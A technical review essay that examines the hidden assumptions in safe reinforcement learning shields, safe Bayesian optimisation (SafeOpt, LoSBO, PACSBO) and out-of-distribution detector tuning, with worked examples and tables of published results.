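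The safety rule itself can contain knowledge about the system. In the racing game, the accident that counts is a spin, in which the car leaves the road and keeps rotating. The shield instead enforces a rule against staying off the road for consecutive steps. According to the paper, leaving the road is not yet a violation but tends to lead to one. Using this early warning sign is sensible engineering, but the designer needed prior knowledge of how spins begin to write the rule.

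### What dynamic shielding achieved

Waga and colleagues compared dynamic shielding with ordinary training and with the "safe padding" of *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* on seven benchmarks. They trained 30 agents with each method on each benchmark. Dynamic shielding had the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour on every benchmark.

The benefit varied a great deal. In the racing game, the number of such episodes fell by about 77% compared with ordinary training. In GridWorld, where a robot crosses a five-by-five grid and has to avoid the walls and a second robot that moves at random, the average number of episodes with a collision fell by only a fifth, from 6,996 to 5,623. Safe padding did worse there than no protection, with 7,322. It had shown promising results when some prior knowledge of the system was available, but in this experiment it had none.

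Shielding during training did not always produce a safer agent. On GridWorld, 73% of test episodes were free of undesired behaviour after training with dynamic shielding, compared with 80% after ordinary training. The average reward was also lower with shielding, at 0.07 compared with 0.37. Waga and colleagues think this is probably because merging blocked some useful exploration along with the dangerous kind. In the taxi task, however, shielding raised the share of safe test episodes from 57% to 100%.

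The paper also has a safety theorem, which guarantees that the shield prevents every violation if the learned model is an abstraction of the real environment, meaning that the model covers every sequence of moves possible in reality and gives the same outcome for each. Classical shielding places essentially the same condition on the engineer's model, but at the start of training rather than the end.

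Waga and colleagues argue that the learned model eventually meets the condition with respect to the actions the shield allows. This requires that the agent eventually explore all available actions and that episodes last long enough to reach every state. The result therefore describes safety in the limit and does not bound the number of accidents before then. An agent that has to explore everything the shield permits will discover many dangers through accidents.

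### Letting the environment be random

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption of determinism. Its algorithm also starts from a tree of recorded sequences and merges states, but it uses statistical tests to decide whether two states have similar futures and estimates a probability for each transition. The shield then calculates how likely each action is to lead to a violation within a fixed number of steps. In the experiments, the shield looked two steps ahead and blocked any action whose chance of staying safe was below 95% of the safest action's chance.

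The method needs a function that turns each state into a safety-relevant observation. The experiments use grids with slippery tiles and pits, and the function reports the type of terrain and which of the four neighbouring tiles contain a pit. A shield that receives "pit on the right" has to learn only that moving right from such a tile ends badly, and how often the agent slips. It doesn't have to discover where the pits are. On a real building site, somebody would have to build the detector that reports the pit. The problem statement lists the function as given, while the abstract mentions only that the learned models represent "the safety-relevant aspects of the environment".

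Tappler and colleagues use two rules for untried actions. During training, the model treats an untried action as leaving the state's safety unchanged, so that the agent can explore. The final shield treats an untried action as a violation. This is sensible, because the agent no longer needs to explore once training is over. But it doesn't make training safer, and the agent completes its first 1,000 episodes with a shield that allows every action.

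They tested the method on 24 grids, three layouts in eight sizes each, and repeated each experiment 30 times. In the layout with pits close to the best route, both shielded and unshielded agents consistently fell into pits at first. On the fourth-smallest grid, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took about twice as long. On the two largest grids, unshielded agents still did not reach the goal reliably after 30,000 episodes. In another layout, with pits farther from the best routes, the shield made hardly any difference at any size.

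Tappler and colleagues call their approach "model-free", although it learns a model and computes the shield from it. They evidently mean that no one has to supply the model in advance, but a reader who knows only the textbook meaning could misunderstand them. They acknowledge in their conclusion that the method cannot enforce absolute safety because the agent has to experience some violations.

### Labels instead of a model

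Both methods rely on a short list of observations that an engineer chose for the shield. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) also removes that list. Its method, *latent shielding*, builds on Dreamer, an agent that learns to compress images and other observations into an internal description and to predict how this description will change. Before each action, the shield uses the learned model to simulate several possible futures a few steps ahead. If too many of them contain an unsafe state, the shield looks for a different action.

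The shield needs examples to learn what an unsafe state looks like. He et al. assume a function that labels the environment's current state as safe or unsafe at every time step. They call this "a weaker assumption" than the abstraction that earlier shields require, and compare it to a second reward with only two values.

That reply is correct but incomplete. A classical shield also has to observe the facts its safety rule refers to, and it needs a model of the dynamics as well. A label describes only the present state, so providing one takes less knowledge than predicting which actions will lead to danger. But a model can represent a cliff as dangerous before anything has fallen off it, whereas the label, like the failure signal in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, arrives only after the car has fallen.

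The labelling function may also need better access to the environment than the agent has. He et al. describe the environment as only partially observable to the agent, but their labelling function takes the true state as input. A simulator can supply that state, but a real robot would need a sensor or a human observer that can recognise violations the robot's camera may miss.

Latent shielding starts with the shield switched off, because an untrained model might label every state unsafe and the shield would then stop the agent from collecting the data that could correct the model. In one of the two test environments, a grid that the agent sees as an image, the agent trained without a shield for ten episodes of 500 steps each. The shield was then on in every third episode, later in every second, and permanently after 30 episodes.

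One rival method in the experiments, *bounded prescience shielding*, is a useful comparison because it had access to the simulator's own program and so could look ahead with the true dynamics. The table gives the average number of violations during training over five agents.

| Environment | No shield | Latent shielding | Shield with access to the simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed grid | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
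| Grids that vary | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| Car near a cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 90 | 58 | 24 |
| Car near a cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 158 | 92 | 80 |

On the fixed grid, latent shielding prevented almost half of the violations, and a correct model prevented all of them. On the varying grids, latent shielding prevented about 8%. That reduction is much smaller than the variation between agents (the standard deviations were 1,852 and 4,686), so it may be due to chance. When the car's controls stuck half the time, 80 violations remained even with the true dynamics, and the learned model did nearly as well.

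He and colleagues say that their method loses the formal guarantees of classical shielding. They call the visits to unsafe states during training "a necessary sacrifice", unless the agent can train somewhere else beforehand. Whether the sacrifice is acceptable depends on how much harm a violation does. It does none in a game and little when a laboratory robot bumps into a foam wall. For a car on a public road, 1,262 violations would be unacceptable, even if the alternative were 2,306.

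### A guarantee that depends on the learned model

*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) recovers part of the guarantee. Its shield also simulates futures in a learned model. At every step it estimates the probability that the agent will stay safe for the next *n* steps, and if this is too low, a separate backup policy takes over. As in latent shielding, the shield is given labels at every step that describe a true state the agent cannot observe directly.

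Their theorem concerns the accuracy of the estimate. Suppose the shield should estimate the probability of staying safe to within *ε*, and should succeed in doing so with probability at least 1 − *δ*. It is enough to simulate

*m* ≥ (2/*ε*²) · ln(2/*δ*)

futures, provided that in every state the learned model differs from the true dynamics by at most *ε*²/(2*n*²). The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

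With *ε* = 0.1, *δ* = 0.05 and *n* = 20 steps, the shield needs 738 simulated futures, which a modern computer can manage. The condition on the model is far more demanding, because the divergence must not exceed 0.0000125 in any state. This keeps the model's probability for any next-step event within 0.25 percentage points of the true probability. Over 20 steps these errors can add up to 5 percentage points, half of the permitted error. The other half allows for error from the simulation.

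Goodall and Belardinelli call the condition "quite strong" and write that it may hold only once the agent has explored the whole state space sufficiently. They suggest that accuracy in the safety-relevant part might be enough in practice. This would help less than it seems to, because the safety-relevant part includes the dangerous states, which a careful agent visits least. The agent also has to learn a backup policy, which must have converged before the shield can rely on it. Both conditions are hidden assumptions because the abstract claims "strong probabilistic safety guarantees" without mentioning them, although Goodall and Belardinelli discuss them frankly in the body of the paper.

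The method works reasonably well in practice. On three robot navigation tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark, its simplest version had between 43% and 63% fewer training violations than a strong competitor that penalises violations without a shield. On the easiest task, it averaged 9,354 violations and the competitor averaged 24,996. The shielded agents earned less reward in the same training time, and thousands of violations remained, as with the other learned shields.

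### Collecting the data before training starts

An agent could avoid violations from its first step if someone else had already gathered the data. In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, Reed and Lahijanian (2024) use previously gathered data to build a shield for systems with continuous states, such as spacecraft. They object that earlier shields built from data guarantee safety only for the learned model, not necessarily for the real system. Their guarantee covers the real system because their abstraction includes a margin for errors in the learned model.

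The margin depends on known bounds on the system's smoothness and noise, even though the title calls the system "unknown", and the data must be independent samples of the system's behaviour. The bound on noise is necessary for a guarantee with no time limit. As Reed and Lahijanian explain, if random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, one will eventually push the system out of any bounded region.

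*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each transition probability in the model with a range, calculated from data, that contains the true value with high confidence. The shield uses the worst values in every range. It also tracks a *violation budget*, the remaining probability with which the agent may break the rule.

Suppose a warehouse robot has a risk budget of 5% and is about to cross an aisle. If the aisle stays clear, the remaining risk of a collision is 2%. If a person steps out, it is 50%. Past data suggest that someone steps out 6% of the time, but the true figure could be from 3% to 9%. A shield that uses the 6% estimate calculates a risk of 0.94 × 2% + 0.06 × 50% = 4.9% and lets the robot cross. The robust shield uses the worst case of 9%, calculates a risk of 0.91 × 2% + 0.09 × 50% = 6.3%, and blocks the crossing.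 Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that shields based on single estimates violated the required safety level in their experiments.

They also prove that, under mild conditions, their shield allows exactly the policies that are safe for the whole set of possible probabilities, so it is no stricter than necessary. As more data arrive, the ranges shrink and the agent gets more freedom.

This is probably the clearest progress among the learned shields, because the guarantee holds during training as well as afterwards. The method still requires a safety rule, a function that labels states, and a finite set of observations that keeps the information relevant to safety. It also requires what the introduction calls "some prior data on the dynamics", from earlier runs or a simulator. To learn how often people step into the aisle, a robot has to cross it many times before the shield exists. If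 those runs took place in the real warehouse, any accidents happened before training and aren't counted as training violations. If they took place in a simulator, the guarantee depends on whether the simulator matches the warehouse.

### Generating the model automatically

The engineer's work can also be automated without learning. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library that computes shields and connects them to standard training programs. The paper also provides MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid environments. For these, the software translates each environment's definition into the formal model the shield needs, so the user does not have to write one.

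This works because a MiniGridSafe environment is already a complete description of its own rules. The grid's designer has supplied the model, and the software converts it to another format. For any other environment, the user has to write the model in a specialised language, along with the safety rule, the highest acceptable risk, and a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. A mistake in that function is as dangerous as a mistake in the model. If it places the robot one square too far to the left, the shield will assess the risk of each move from the wrong square and may allow an unsafe one.

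Pranger and Könighofer do not claim that their tool is free of assumptions. They state in the second sentence of their abstract that shielding assumes domain knowledge in the form of a model, and they describe writing the model as "the remaining requirement". Someone deciding whether to use the tool can therefore learn what it needs from the abstract.

### What each method removes, keeps and adds

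Classical shielding requires a safety rule, a conservative abstraction and a way to observe the abstract state. The table compares the later methods against these three requirements.

| Method | Removes | Keeps | Adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamic shielding (Waga and colleagues) | The given model of how the environment behaves | The safety rule and a finite set of observations | Accidents during training, and a ban on randomness that the shield cannot observe |
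| Shields from automata learning with probabilities (Tappler and colleagues) | The given model, and the need for determinism | The safety rule and a function that reports safety-relevant facts | Accidents during training |
| Latent shielding (He and colleagues) | The given model and the hand-picked observations | The safety rule, as a safe or unsafe label for every state | Accidents during training, an initial period without a shield, and the loss of formal guarantees |
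| Approximate model-based shielding (Goodall and Belardinelli) | The given model and the hand-picked observations | The safety rule and labels at every step | Accidents during training, and a guarantee that needs a very accurate learned model and a reliable backup policy |
| Shielding under unknown dynamics (Reed and Lahijanian) | The given finite model | The safety rule and labelled regions | Independent data collected in advance, and known limits on smoothness and noise |
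| Robust shielding (Hamel-De le Court and colleagues) | Known transition probabilities | The safety rule, state labels and a finite abstraction | Earlier data or a simulator, and a small chance that the guarantee is wrong |
| TempestPy (Pranger and Könighofer) | Hand-written models, but only for MiniGridSafe | The safety rule and a risk threshold, and elsewhere the model and a translation function | An environment whose definition the software can translate |

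## What must a safe exploration algorithm know about the function it explores?

Unlike learned shields, which need accidents to learn from, safe Bayesian optimisation is meant to avoid accidents from the first trial. It starts from a setting known to be safe and tries a new one only if earlier trials imply that it is safe too. Researchers have used it to tune robot controllers and tested it for electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. But judging whether an untried setting is safe depends on a number for how sharply the results can vary from one setting to another, and nobody has a reliable way to obtain that number before the trials begin.

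### How SafeOpt works

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind. An unknown function *f* gives every setting *x* a score, and each trial returns that score plus noise. The algorithm looks for the setting with the highest score, but it must never try one that scores below a threshold *h*. In spinal therapy, *x* could be a stimulation pattern and *f* the patient's comfort.

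Sui and colleagues call this "clearly a hopeless task" without assumptions about *f*, for much the same reason as in the closed-door example. Their first assumption is a starting set of settings known to be safe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extends SafeOpt to robots with several safety rules, and suggests taking the starting set from a simulation or from domain knowledge. The paper also states that it does not assume access to a model of the system. A simulation is such a model, although it only has to identify one safe setting, which may perform badly. The starting set also limits what the algorithm can find, because SafeOpt will never reach the best setting if a wide band of unsafe ones lies in between.

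To judge untried settings, SafeOpt uses a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. The developer chooses a *kernel*, a formula *k*(*x*, *x′*) for how closely the scores at two settings are related. For most kernels this is 1 when the settings are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on a number called the length scale. After each trial, the Gaussian process gives every setting an estimated score *μ*(*x*) and a standard deviation *σ*(*x*), which is small near settings the algorithm has already tried. Each round then has three steps:

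1. Draw a band around the estimate, from *μ*(*x*) − *βσ*(*x*) to *μ*(*x*) + *βσ*(*x*).
2. Add to the safe set every setting where the bottom of the band is at or above *h*.
3. Within the safe set, find the settings that might be the best and those that might help to enlarge the set. Of these, try the one with the widest band.

The original version has a stricter second step. It takes the bottom of the band at a setting already in the safe set and subtracts the most the score could fall between that setting and the new one. This requires a known Lipschitz constant *L*, the limit on steepness that Liaw and Plaut's algorithm also needs.

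If the band contains *f* everywhere and in every round, the algorithm never tries an unsafe setting. So safety depends on making *β* large enough.

### Where the norm enters

Sui and colleagues prove that the band contains *f* with probability at least 1 − *δ* if its half-width is √*β*_*t* · *σ*(*x*), where

*β*_*t* = 2*B* + 300 *γ*_*t* log³(*t*/*δ*).

Here *t* is the round number, *γ*_*t* measures how much *t* trials can reveal about *f*, and *B* is an upper bound on the square of *f*'s reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm. This *norm* measures roughly how widely and how sharply *f* varies. It depends on the kernel, so the same function can have a small norm under one kernel and an infinite norm under another.

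The need for a known *B* is a hidden assumption. The abstract mentions only "regularity conditions", and the algorithm's listed inputs include the kernel, *L*, the starting set and *h*, but not *B*. The norm is automatically finite if there are finitely many settings and the kernel is flexible enough, as correctly stated in a footnote, but the formula needs an actual number.

The formula also gives an extremely wide band. With *δ* = 0.01 and *γ*_*t* = 1, the half-width at the tenth trial is more than 300 standard deviations, whatever *B* is. A band that wide would normally rule out every new setting. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) use a much tighter bound from later work, in which the half-width is *β*_*t* · *σ*(*x*) and

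*β*_*t* = *B* + (*R*/√*λ*) · √(2 ln(det(*I* + *K*_*t*/*λ*)/*δ*)).

*B* now bounds the norm itself, *R* limits the noise, *λ* is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes, *I* is the identity matrix, and *K*_*t* is the matrix of kernel values between the settings tried so far. Once the user has supplied *R*, a computer can calculate the second term from the trials, but the first term still has to come from outside the trials.

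Many successors have the same requirement. *B* appears in the safety lemma of *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows many more kinds of noise but still assumes a known norm.

### An unsafe setting that passes the test

Suppose engineers want the warehouse robot to drive faster, and test its braking with a dummy in place of a person. The score is the clearance in centimetres beyond the required half metre, so *h* = 0. At the current speed, the robot scores 20. The next candidate speed is 0.2 metres per second higher, and the kernel value between the two speeds is 0.8. For simplicity, assume that there is no noise, so *β* = *B*, and that the Gaussian process predicts a score of 0 at every speed before it has any data.

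- The estimate for the higher speed is 0.8 × 20 = 16 cm.
- The standard deviation is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6.
- The bottom of the band is therefore 16 − 0.6*B*.

If the engineers enter *B* = 25, the bottom of the band is 1 cm, and the algorithm classifies the higher speed as safe. If they enter *B* = 50, the bottom is −14 cm, and the algorithm rules that speed out.

Now suppose that the true clearance at the higher speed is −10 cm, which breaks the rule. The smallest norm of any function that gives 20 at one speed and −10 at the other is

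√((20² + 10² + 2 × 0.8 × 20 × 10) / (1 − 0.8²)) ≈ 47.7.

So *B* = 25 was too small. The engineers could not have learned this from the first trial, because a clearance of 20 cm is consistent with any norm of 20 or more. They would learn it only when the second trial broke the rule.

### The algorithm with the proof and the algorithm that runs

According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation of SafeOpt they know of replaces the theoretical *β* with a hand-chosen one, and they cite published examples that use 2, 3 or 4. The safety guarantee then no longer applies, because the theorem assumes the theoretical *β*. A hand-chosen value can still work well, as several robot experiments show. If crashes do little harm, engineers can also adjust it by trial and error. But SafeOpt is meant for cases where even one failure is unacceptable, so engineers can't tune *β* this way.

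To test how much this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10. For each function, they created 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and checked whether the band with *β* = 2 contained the whole function. The band failed on an average of 2,727 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882 between functions. Since the count must lie between 0 and 10,000, a spread this large means that the band nearly always failed for some functions and hardly ever for others, and a user would not know which kind they had.

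A band can fail without leading to an unsafe trial, so they also ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function. With *β* = 2, 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting. They then used the theoretical *β* with *δ* = 0.01, which allows at most 1% of runs to be unsafe. With *B* wrongly set to 2.5, 1,338 runs were unsafe, compared with none when *B* was set to the true norm. The table shows their results for all 100 functions, with those two failure rates listed as the worst cases. The last row shows LoSBO, their own alternative.

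| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst case | Runs that never started | Final performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *β* = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| *B* = 2.5 (too small) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| *B* = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| *B* = 20 (too large) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

With *B* = 2.5, the average failure rate is below the permitted 1%, but this does not show that the guarantee held, because the theorem guarantees at least 99% safety for each function separately. The distinction matters in practice because a hospital or a robot company normally has just one function to optimise.

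Entering a very large *B* does not solve the problem either. Even with the correct value, 30% of runs never started, and this rose to 68% when the value was doubled. Fiedler and colleagues add that users cannot judge what value would be cautious.

The correct norm is also not enough if the kernel is wrong. In another experiment, the algorithm had the true norm but a length scale four times too long. The paper reports unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, since the worst function cannot have a lower rate than the average, but both are far above 1%. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) acknowledges that the safety statement depends in practice on the choice and calibration of the kernel, and on the assumptions about the norm and the noise.

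Fiedler and colleagues call the version with the computable bound Real-β-SafeOpt. The program now uses the same bound as the proof, but the user still has to supply *B*. In a later summary, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that established engineering knowledge cannot at present provide a reliable bound on the norm. Mathematicians can describe the norm in many ways, for instance as a kind of energy that grows with rapid oscillations, but none of these descriptions lets an engineer convert a statement such as "this robot brakes smoothly" into a number.

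### A slope limit instead of a norm

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization) uses the Gaussian process only to choose among settings that are already known to be safe. To decide which settings are safe, it uses the Lipschitz constant *L* and a limit *E* on the size of the noise. After a trial at *x* with the measured result *y*, it adds every setting *x′* for which

*y* − *E* − *L* · *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≥ *h*,

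where *d* is the distance between the two settings. The proof is very short. The true score at *x* is at least *y* − *E*, and it can fall by at most *L* times the distance on the way to *x′*. If *L* and *E* are correct, safety is certain rather than just probable, and neither the kernel nor *β* can affect it.

If the constant *L* is too small, the rule fails in the same way as SafeOpt's. Suppose the robot's engineers set *E* to 2 cm and *L* to 6 cm per 0.1 metres per second, assuming that each extra 0.1 metres per second reduces the clearance by at most 6 cm. For the higher speed, LoSBO calculates 20 − 2 − 12 = 6 cm and allows the trial. The clearance actually falls by 30 cm, so a correct *L* would be at least 15 cm per 0.1 metres per second and would have blocked the trial.

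LoSBO had no unsafe runs in the experiments and performed best. But Fiedler and colleagues obtained *L* by evaluating the true function on a fine grid and adding 10% to the steepest slope, which no user can do with an unknown function. The experiments therefore show that LoSBO explores well when *L* is right, but not whether users can find *L*. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of getting close to the best reachable setting.

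Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object in *PACSBO* that the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit are also usually unknown, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is itself delicate. Fiedler and colleagues reply that practitioners understand these quantities and can derive them from physics or a detailed simulation, though they have to judge each case separately.

I find this reply persuasive for systems like the robot.

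An engineer can calculate from a machine's speed and deceleration how much each extra 0.1 metres per second adds to the stopping distance, and can check the answer by measuring. The original SafeOpt already required *L*, a bound on the function's slope, so LoSBO removes one unknown constant without adding another of the same kind. LoSBO does need a strict limit on the noise, whereas many versions of SafeOpt tolerate occasional large errors. The critics have the stronger case when the function is a patient's comfort, because no physical law gives a bound on its slope.

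### Estimating the norm from data

Another repair keeps the norm but estimates it during the trials. The obvious estimate is the norm of the smoothest function that fits the data, but this is never larger than the true norm and usually smaller. In the braking example, the estimate is 20 after the first trial, although the true norm is at least 47.7. An algorithm needs information beyond the measurements to get an upper bound.

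PACSBO, the method of Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, estimates the function's norm with a small neural network and checks the estimate against random functions. It generates many random functions that fit the measurements and calculates their norms. If the estimate is at least the average of these norms plus a margin for chance, PACSBO accepts it, and otherwise increases it. In one illustration with a true norm of 1, the smallest acceptable estimate fell from 5.71 after 5 measurements to 1.71 after 50.

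The guarantee assumes that the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the norm of *f*. Whether this is true depends on how many terms the designer gives each random function and how large the designer allows their coefficients to be. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct functions that violate the assumption, especially ones with a very large norm when there are few measurements and the coefficients are too small.

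*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average with a ranking. The algorithm sorts 1,000 random functions by norm, discards nearly 80 from the top, and uses the largest norm that remains, unless a neural network's estimate is higher. This works if the norm of *f* and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution, because *f* is then unlikely to rank near the top. With the paper's settings, the proved probability of staying safe is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and this figure holds with 99% confidence.

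In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for only two, or 1%, well below the permitted 10%. However, both the test functions and the random functions used to estimate their norms were weighted sums of kernel terms. The measurements also came from the whole range of settings, including parts that a safe algorithm could not visit. These conditions therefore came close to making the assumption true.

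The other experiments are more realistic. The algorithm improved controllers without an unsafe trial in six simulated tasks, including a lunar lander in wind, and in 30 trials on a real pendulum. SafeOpt did worse in the simulations, but it was given incorrect norms. It crashed when the norm was too small and barely explored when the norm was too large. Nobody knows the correct norm for those tasks, so SafeOpt couldn't be tested with it.

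*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) presents a newer method that does not use random functions. It measures *f* on finer and finer grids, records how the norm of the fitted function grows, and extrapolates to an infinitely fine grid. The estimates are very accurate, and the theory is exact in the limit, but with finitely many points the method is partly heuristic, as Wenzel and colleagues explain. In one test the estimated upper bound was 4.49873 and the true norm was 4.49880, so the estimate was slightly too low to be an upper bound.

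According to the abstract, the method needs "only reasonable prior knowledge about the target function". In the body of the paper, it also needs *f* to be smoother than SafeOpt requires, and the user must be able to measure *f* safely and without noise. The tests used up to 513 points for functions of one variable, whereas Fiedler and colleagues allowed SafeOpt 20 trials. These conditions suit the paper's own application, in which engineers replace a slow control program with a fast approximation and can safely run the slow program on any input, but not safe exploration, where the algorithm has to find out which settings are safe to measure.

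### Does an estimate remove the assumption?

Tokmak and colleagues argue in both papers that estimating the bound is better than guessing it. SafeOpt keeps the same *B* however many results contradict it, while their bound changes as data arrive. They also point out that a fixed *B* restricts the possible functions too, so SafeOpt cannot claim to make fewer assumptions. With the 2025 settings, the random functions cover a wide range of norms, up to 500. Even a badly chosen range may do no harm. In a PACSBO experiment with a true norm of 2, SafeOpt made unsafe trials with *B* = 0.4. PACSBO stayed safe although its random functions were also too smooth, because the neural network's estimate was good enough. Tokmak and colleagues concede that the formal guarantee means little in that situation.

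The 2025 paper's limitations section contains the argument that the assumption has only been replaced. *f* is one fixed function, and nobody can sample from the process that produced it. By choosing how to generate the random functions, the designer imposes a prior on *f*. The paper discusses this prior at length, but it is a hidden assumption in the abstract, which promises "statistical guarantees" without mentioning it.

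The measurements may also be unrepresentative, because they all come from settings the algorithm considers safe. Tokmak and colleagues expect the sharpest changes in the unsafe region, and give the example of a system that multiplies its error by a constant *a* at every step. After 100,000 steps, an error of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if *a* = 0.9999, but grows to about 22,000 if *a* = 1.0001. Measurements on the stable side would give little warning of this. Their algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around the settings it has tried. This helps it explore, but the danger is greatest at the edge of the safe set, where the algorithm has to extrapolate.

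The critics are right about the guarantee. In the braking example, the first trial fits norms of 20 and 47.7 equally well, so if an algorithm picks a large enough *B*, that must be due to the designer's choice of random functions. That choice may still be easier to get right than a single number. A designer can start with a wide range and narrow it with data, whereas a large fixed *B* often stops SafeOpt from exploring at all. Tokmak and colleagues also report reliable bounds when the random functions came from a somewhat larger or smaller class than *f*. A harder test would use functions from an unrelated source, restrict the measurements to the safe region, and count how often the estimated norm is too low.

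## Can a monitor recognise failures it has never been shown?

Many monitors, like safe Bayesian optimisation, have to predict danger from safe examples alone. The warehouse alarm, for example, learned only from uneventful driving. Such monitors detect some failures absent from their training data. But developers usually choose a monitor's settings by testing them on examples of failure, so how well it detects other failures depends partly on which examples the developers had.

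### How a detector scores an input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike a model's training data. Developers often add an OOD detector to a neural network that already does another job, such as classifying images from a robot's camera. For each image, the network calculates one number per class, called a *logit*, and picks the class with the highest logit. The simplest detector converts the logits into probabilities and raises an alarm if the highest probability is low. It misses many OOD images because a network can assign a high probability to one class even when the image belongs to none of them.

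Many detectors therefore use the *energy score*, which Mondal and Sundaramoorthi (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting*, define as

*E* = −*T* · ln(e^(*l*₁/*T*) + e^(*l*₂/*T*) + …),

where *l*₁, *l*₂ and so on are the logits and *T* is a number called the temperature. The detector flags the input if *E* is at or above a threshold *τ*.

Suppose the robot's network has three classes: box, person and forklift. Image A has logits of 6, 0 and 0, and image B has logits of 5, 5 and 5. At a temperature of 0.5, A's energy is −6.00 and B's is −5.55, so B looks more unusual. At a temperature of 2, A's energy is −6.19 and B's is −7.20, so A looks more unusual. Most developers set the temperature to 1, which saves them from tuning it but is still a choice.

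Some detectors also change the network's internal activations before calculating the logits. One of them, ReAct, relies on the observation that outliers often cause a few very large activations. It replaces every activation above a clipping level *c* with *c*. If *c* is too high, clipping has no effect, and if it is too low, the network also loses information about normal images.

Developers can choose the threshold from normal data alone, for instance by setting *τ* so that 5% of normal images trigger the alarm. This controls false alarms while conditions stay the same, but it doesn't show how many failures the alarm will catch. The clipping level is harder to choose because every value of *c* has a threshold that gives 5% false alarms, so developers can't tell which value is better until they test them on outliers.

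In *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested seven strategies for selecting a detector without any labels, on 39 tasks with 297 candidate detectors. They judged none of the strategies practically useful, because the selected detectors were only about as good as a leading detector with random settings. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) still described the benefit of label-free selection as limited.

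### Testing on a third data set

If developers tune a detector on one set of outliers and test it on more of the same, the result can be far too optimistic. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test with three data sets:

1. Train the underlying model on a source data set, such as photographs of ten kinds of object.
2. Choose the detector's threshold and other settings so that it separates the source from a second data set.
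3. Measure how accurately it separates the source from a third data set that it has never encountered.

They ran each method on 308 combinations of three data sets, with equal numbers of normal inputs and outliers, so that guessing would score 50%. One method, an ordinary classifier trained to tell the first data set from the second, did so almost perfectly but averaged only 68% when the outliers came from the third. The best method overall, ODIN, averaged less than 80%. Rankings also changed, because the methods with the most freedom to fit the second data set tended to lose the most accuracy on the third.

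The networks in these experiments are old, but the test design is still useful. The warehouse supplier could apply it by tuning the alarm on near misses with people walking upright, then testing it on people crouching.

One response was to build a detector with nothing to tune. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) changes a network's last layer so that it compares activations by direction and ignores their size. The resulting detector did better than ODIN and another leading detector when the researchers tuned those on the wrong outliers. This helps users, who no longer have to find outliers for tuning, although they still have to set a threshold.

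"Hyperparameter-free" is a fair description of what the user receives, but the designers used labelled outliers when developing the method. The new layer multiplies its outputs by a scale, and when they fixed this scale by hand, performance on one pair of data sets ranged from 62% to 97%. They therefore had the network predict the scale, and report that this worked best of several options. They compared design choices on a set of known outliers, where the final design scored 98% and a version with one extra layer scored 90%.

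### When the tuning set changes the ranking

In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of leading detectors on OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, depends on which of the benchmark's outlier sets is used to tune them. They also tested artificial outliers, which developers can make when they have no real ones.

The table shows one of their comparisons. The normal images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the test outliers came from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The scores are AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random outlier as more unusual than a random normal image, so random guessing scores 50%.

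| Detector | Settings to tune | Tuned on random noise | Tuned on adversarial images | Tuned on held-out classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KNN | 1 | 89.55% | 89.55% | 89.60% |
| ReAct | 1 | 85.80% | 85.51% | 86.42% |
| PLF | 7 | 82.47% | 84.70% | 85.55% |
| ASH | 1 | 74.19% | 77.03% | 76.77% |
| VRA | 3 | 71.82% | 85.68% | 86.22% |

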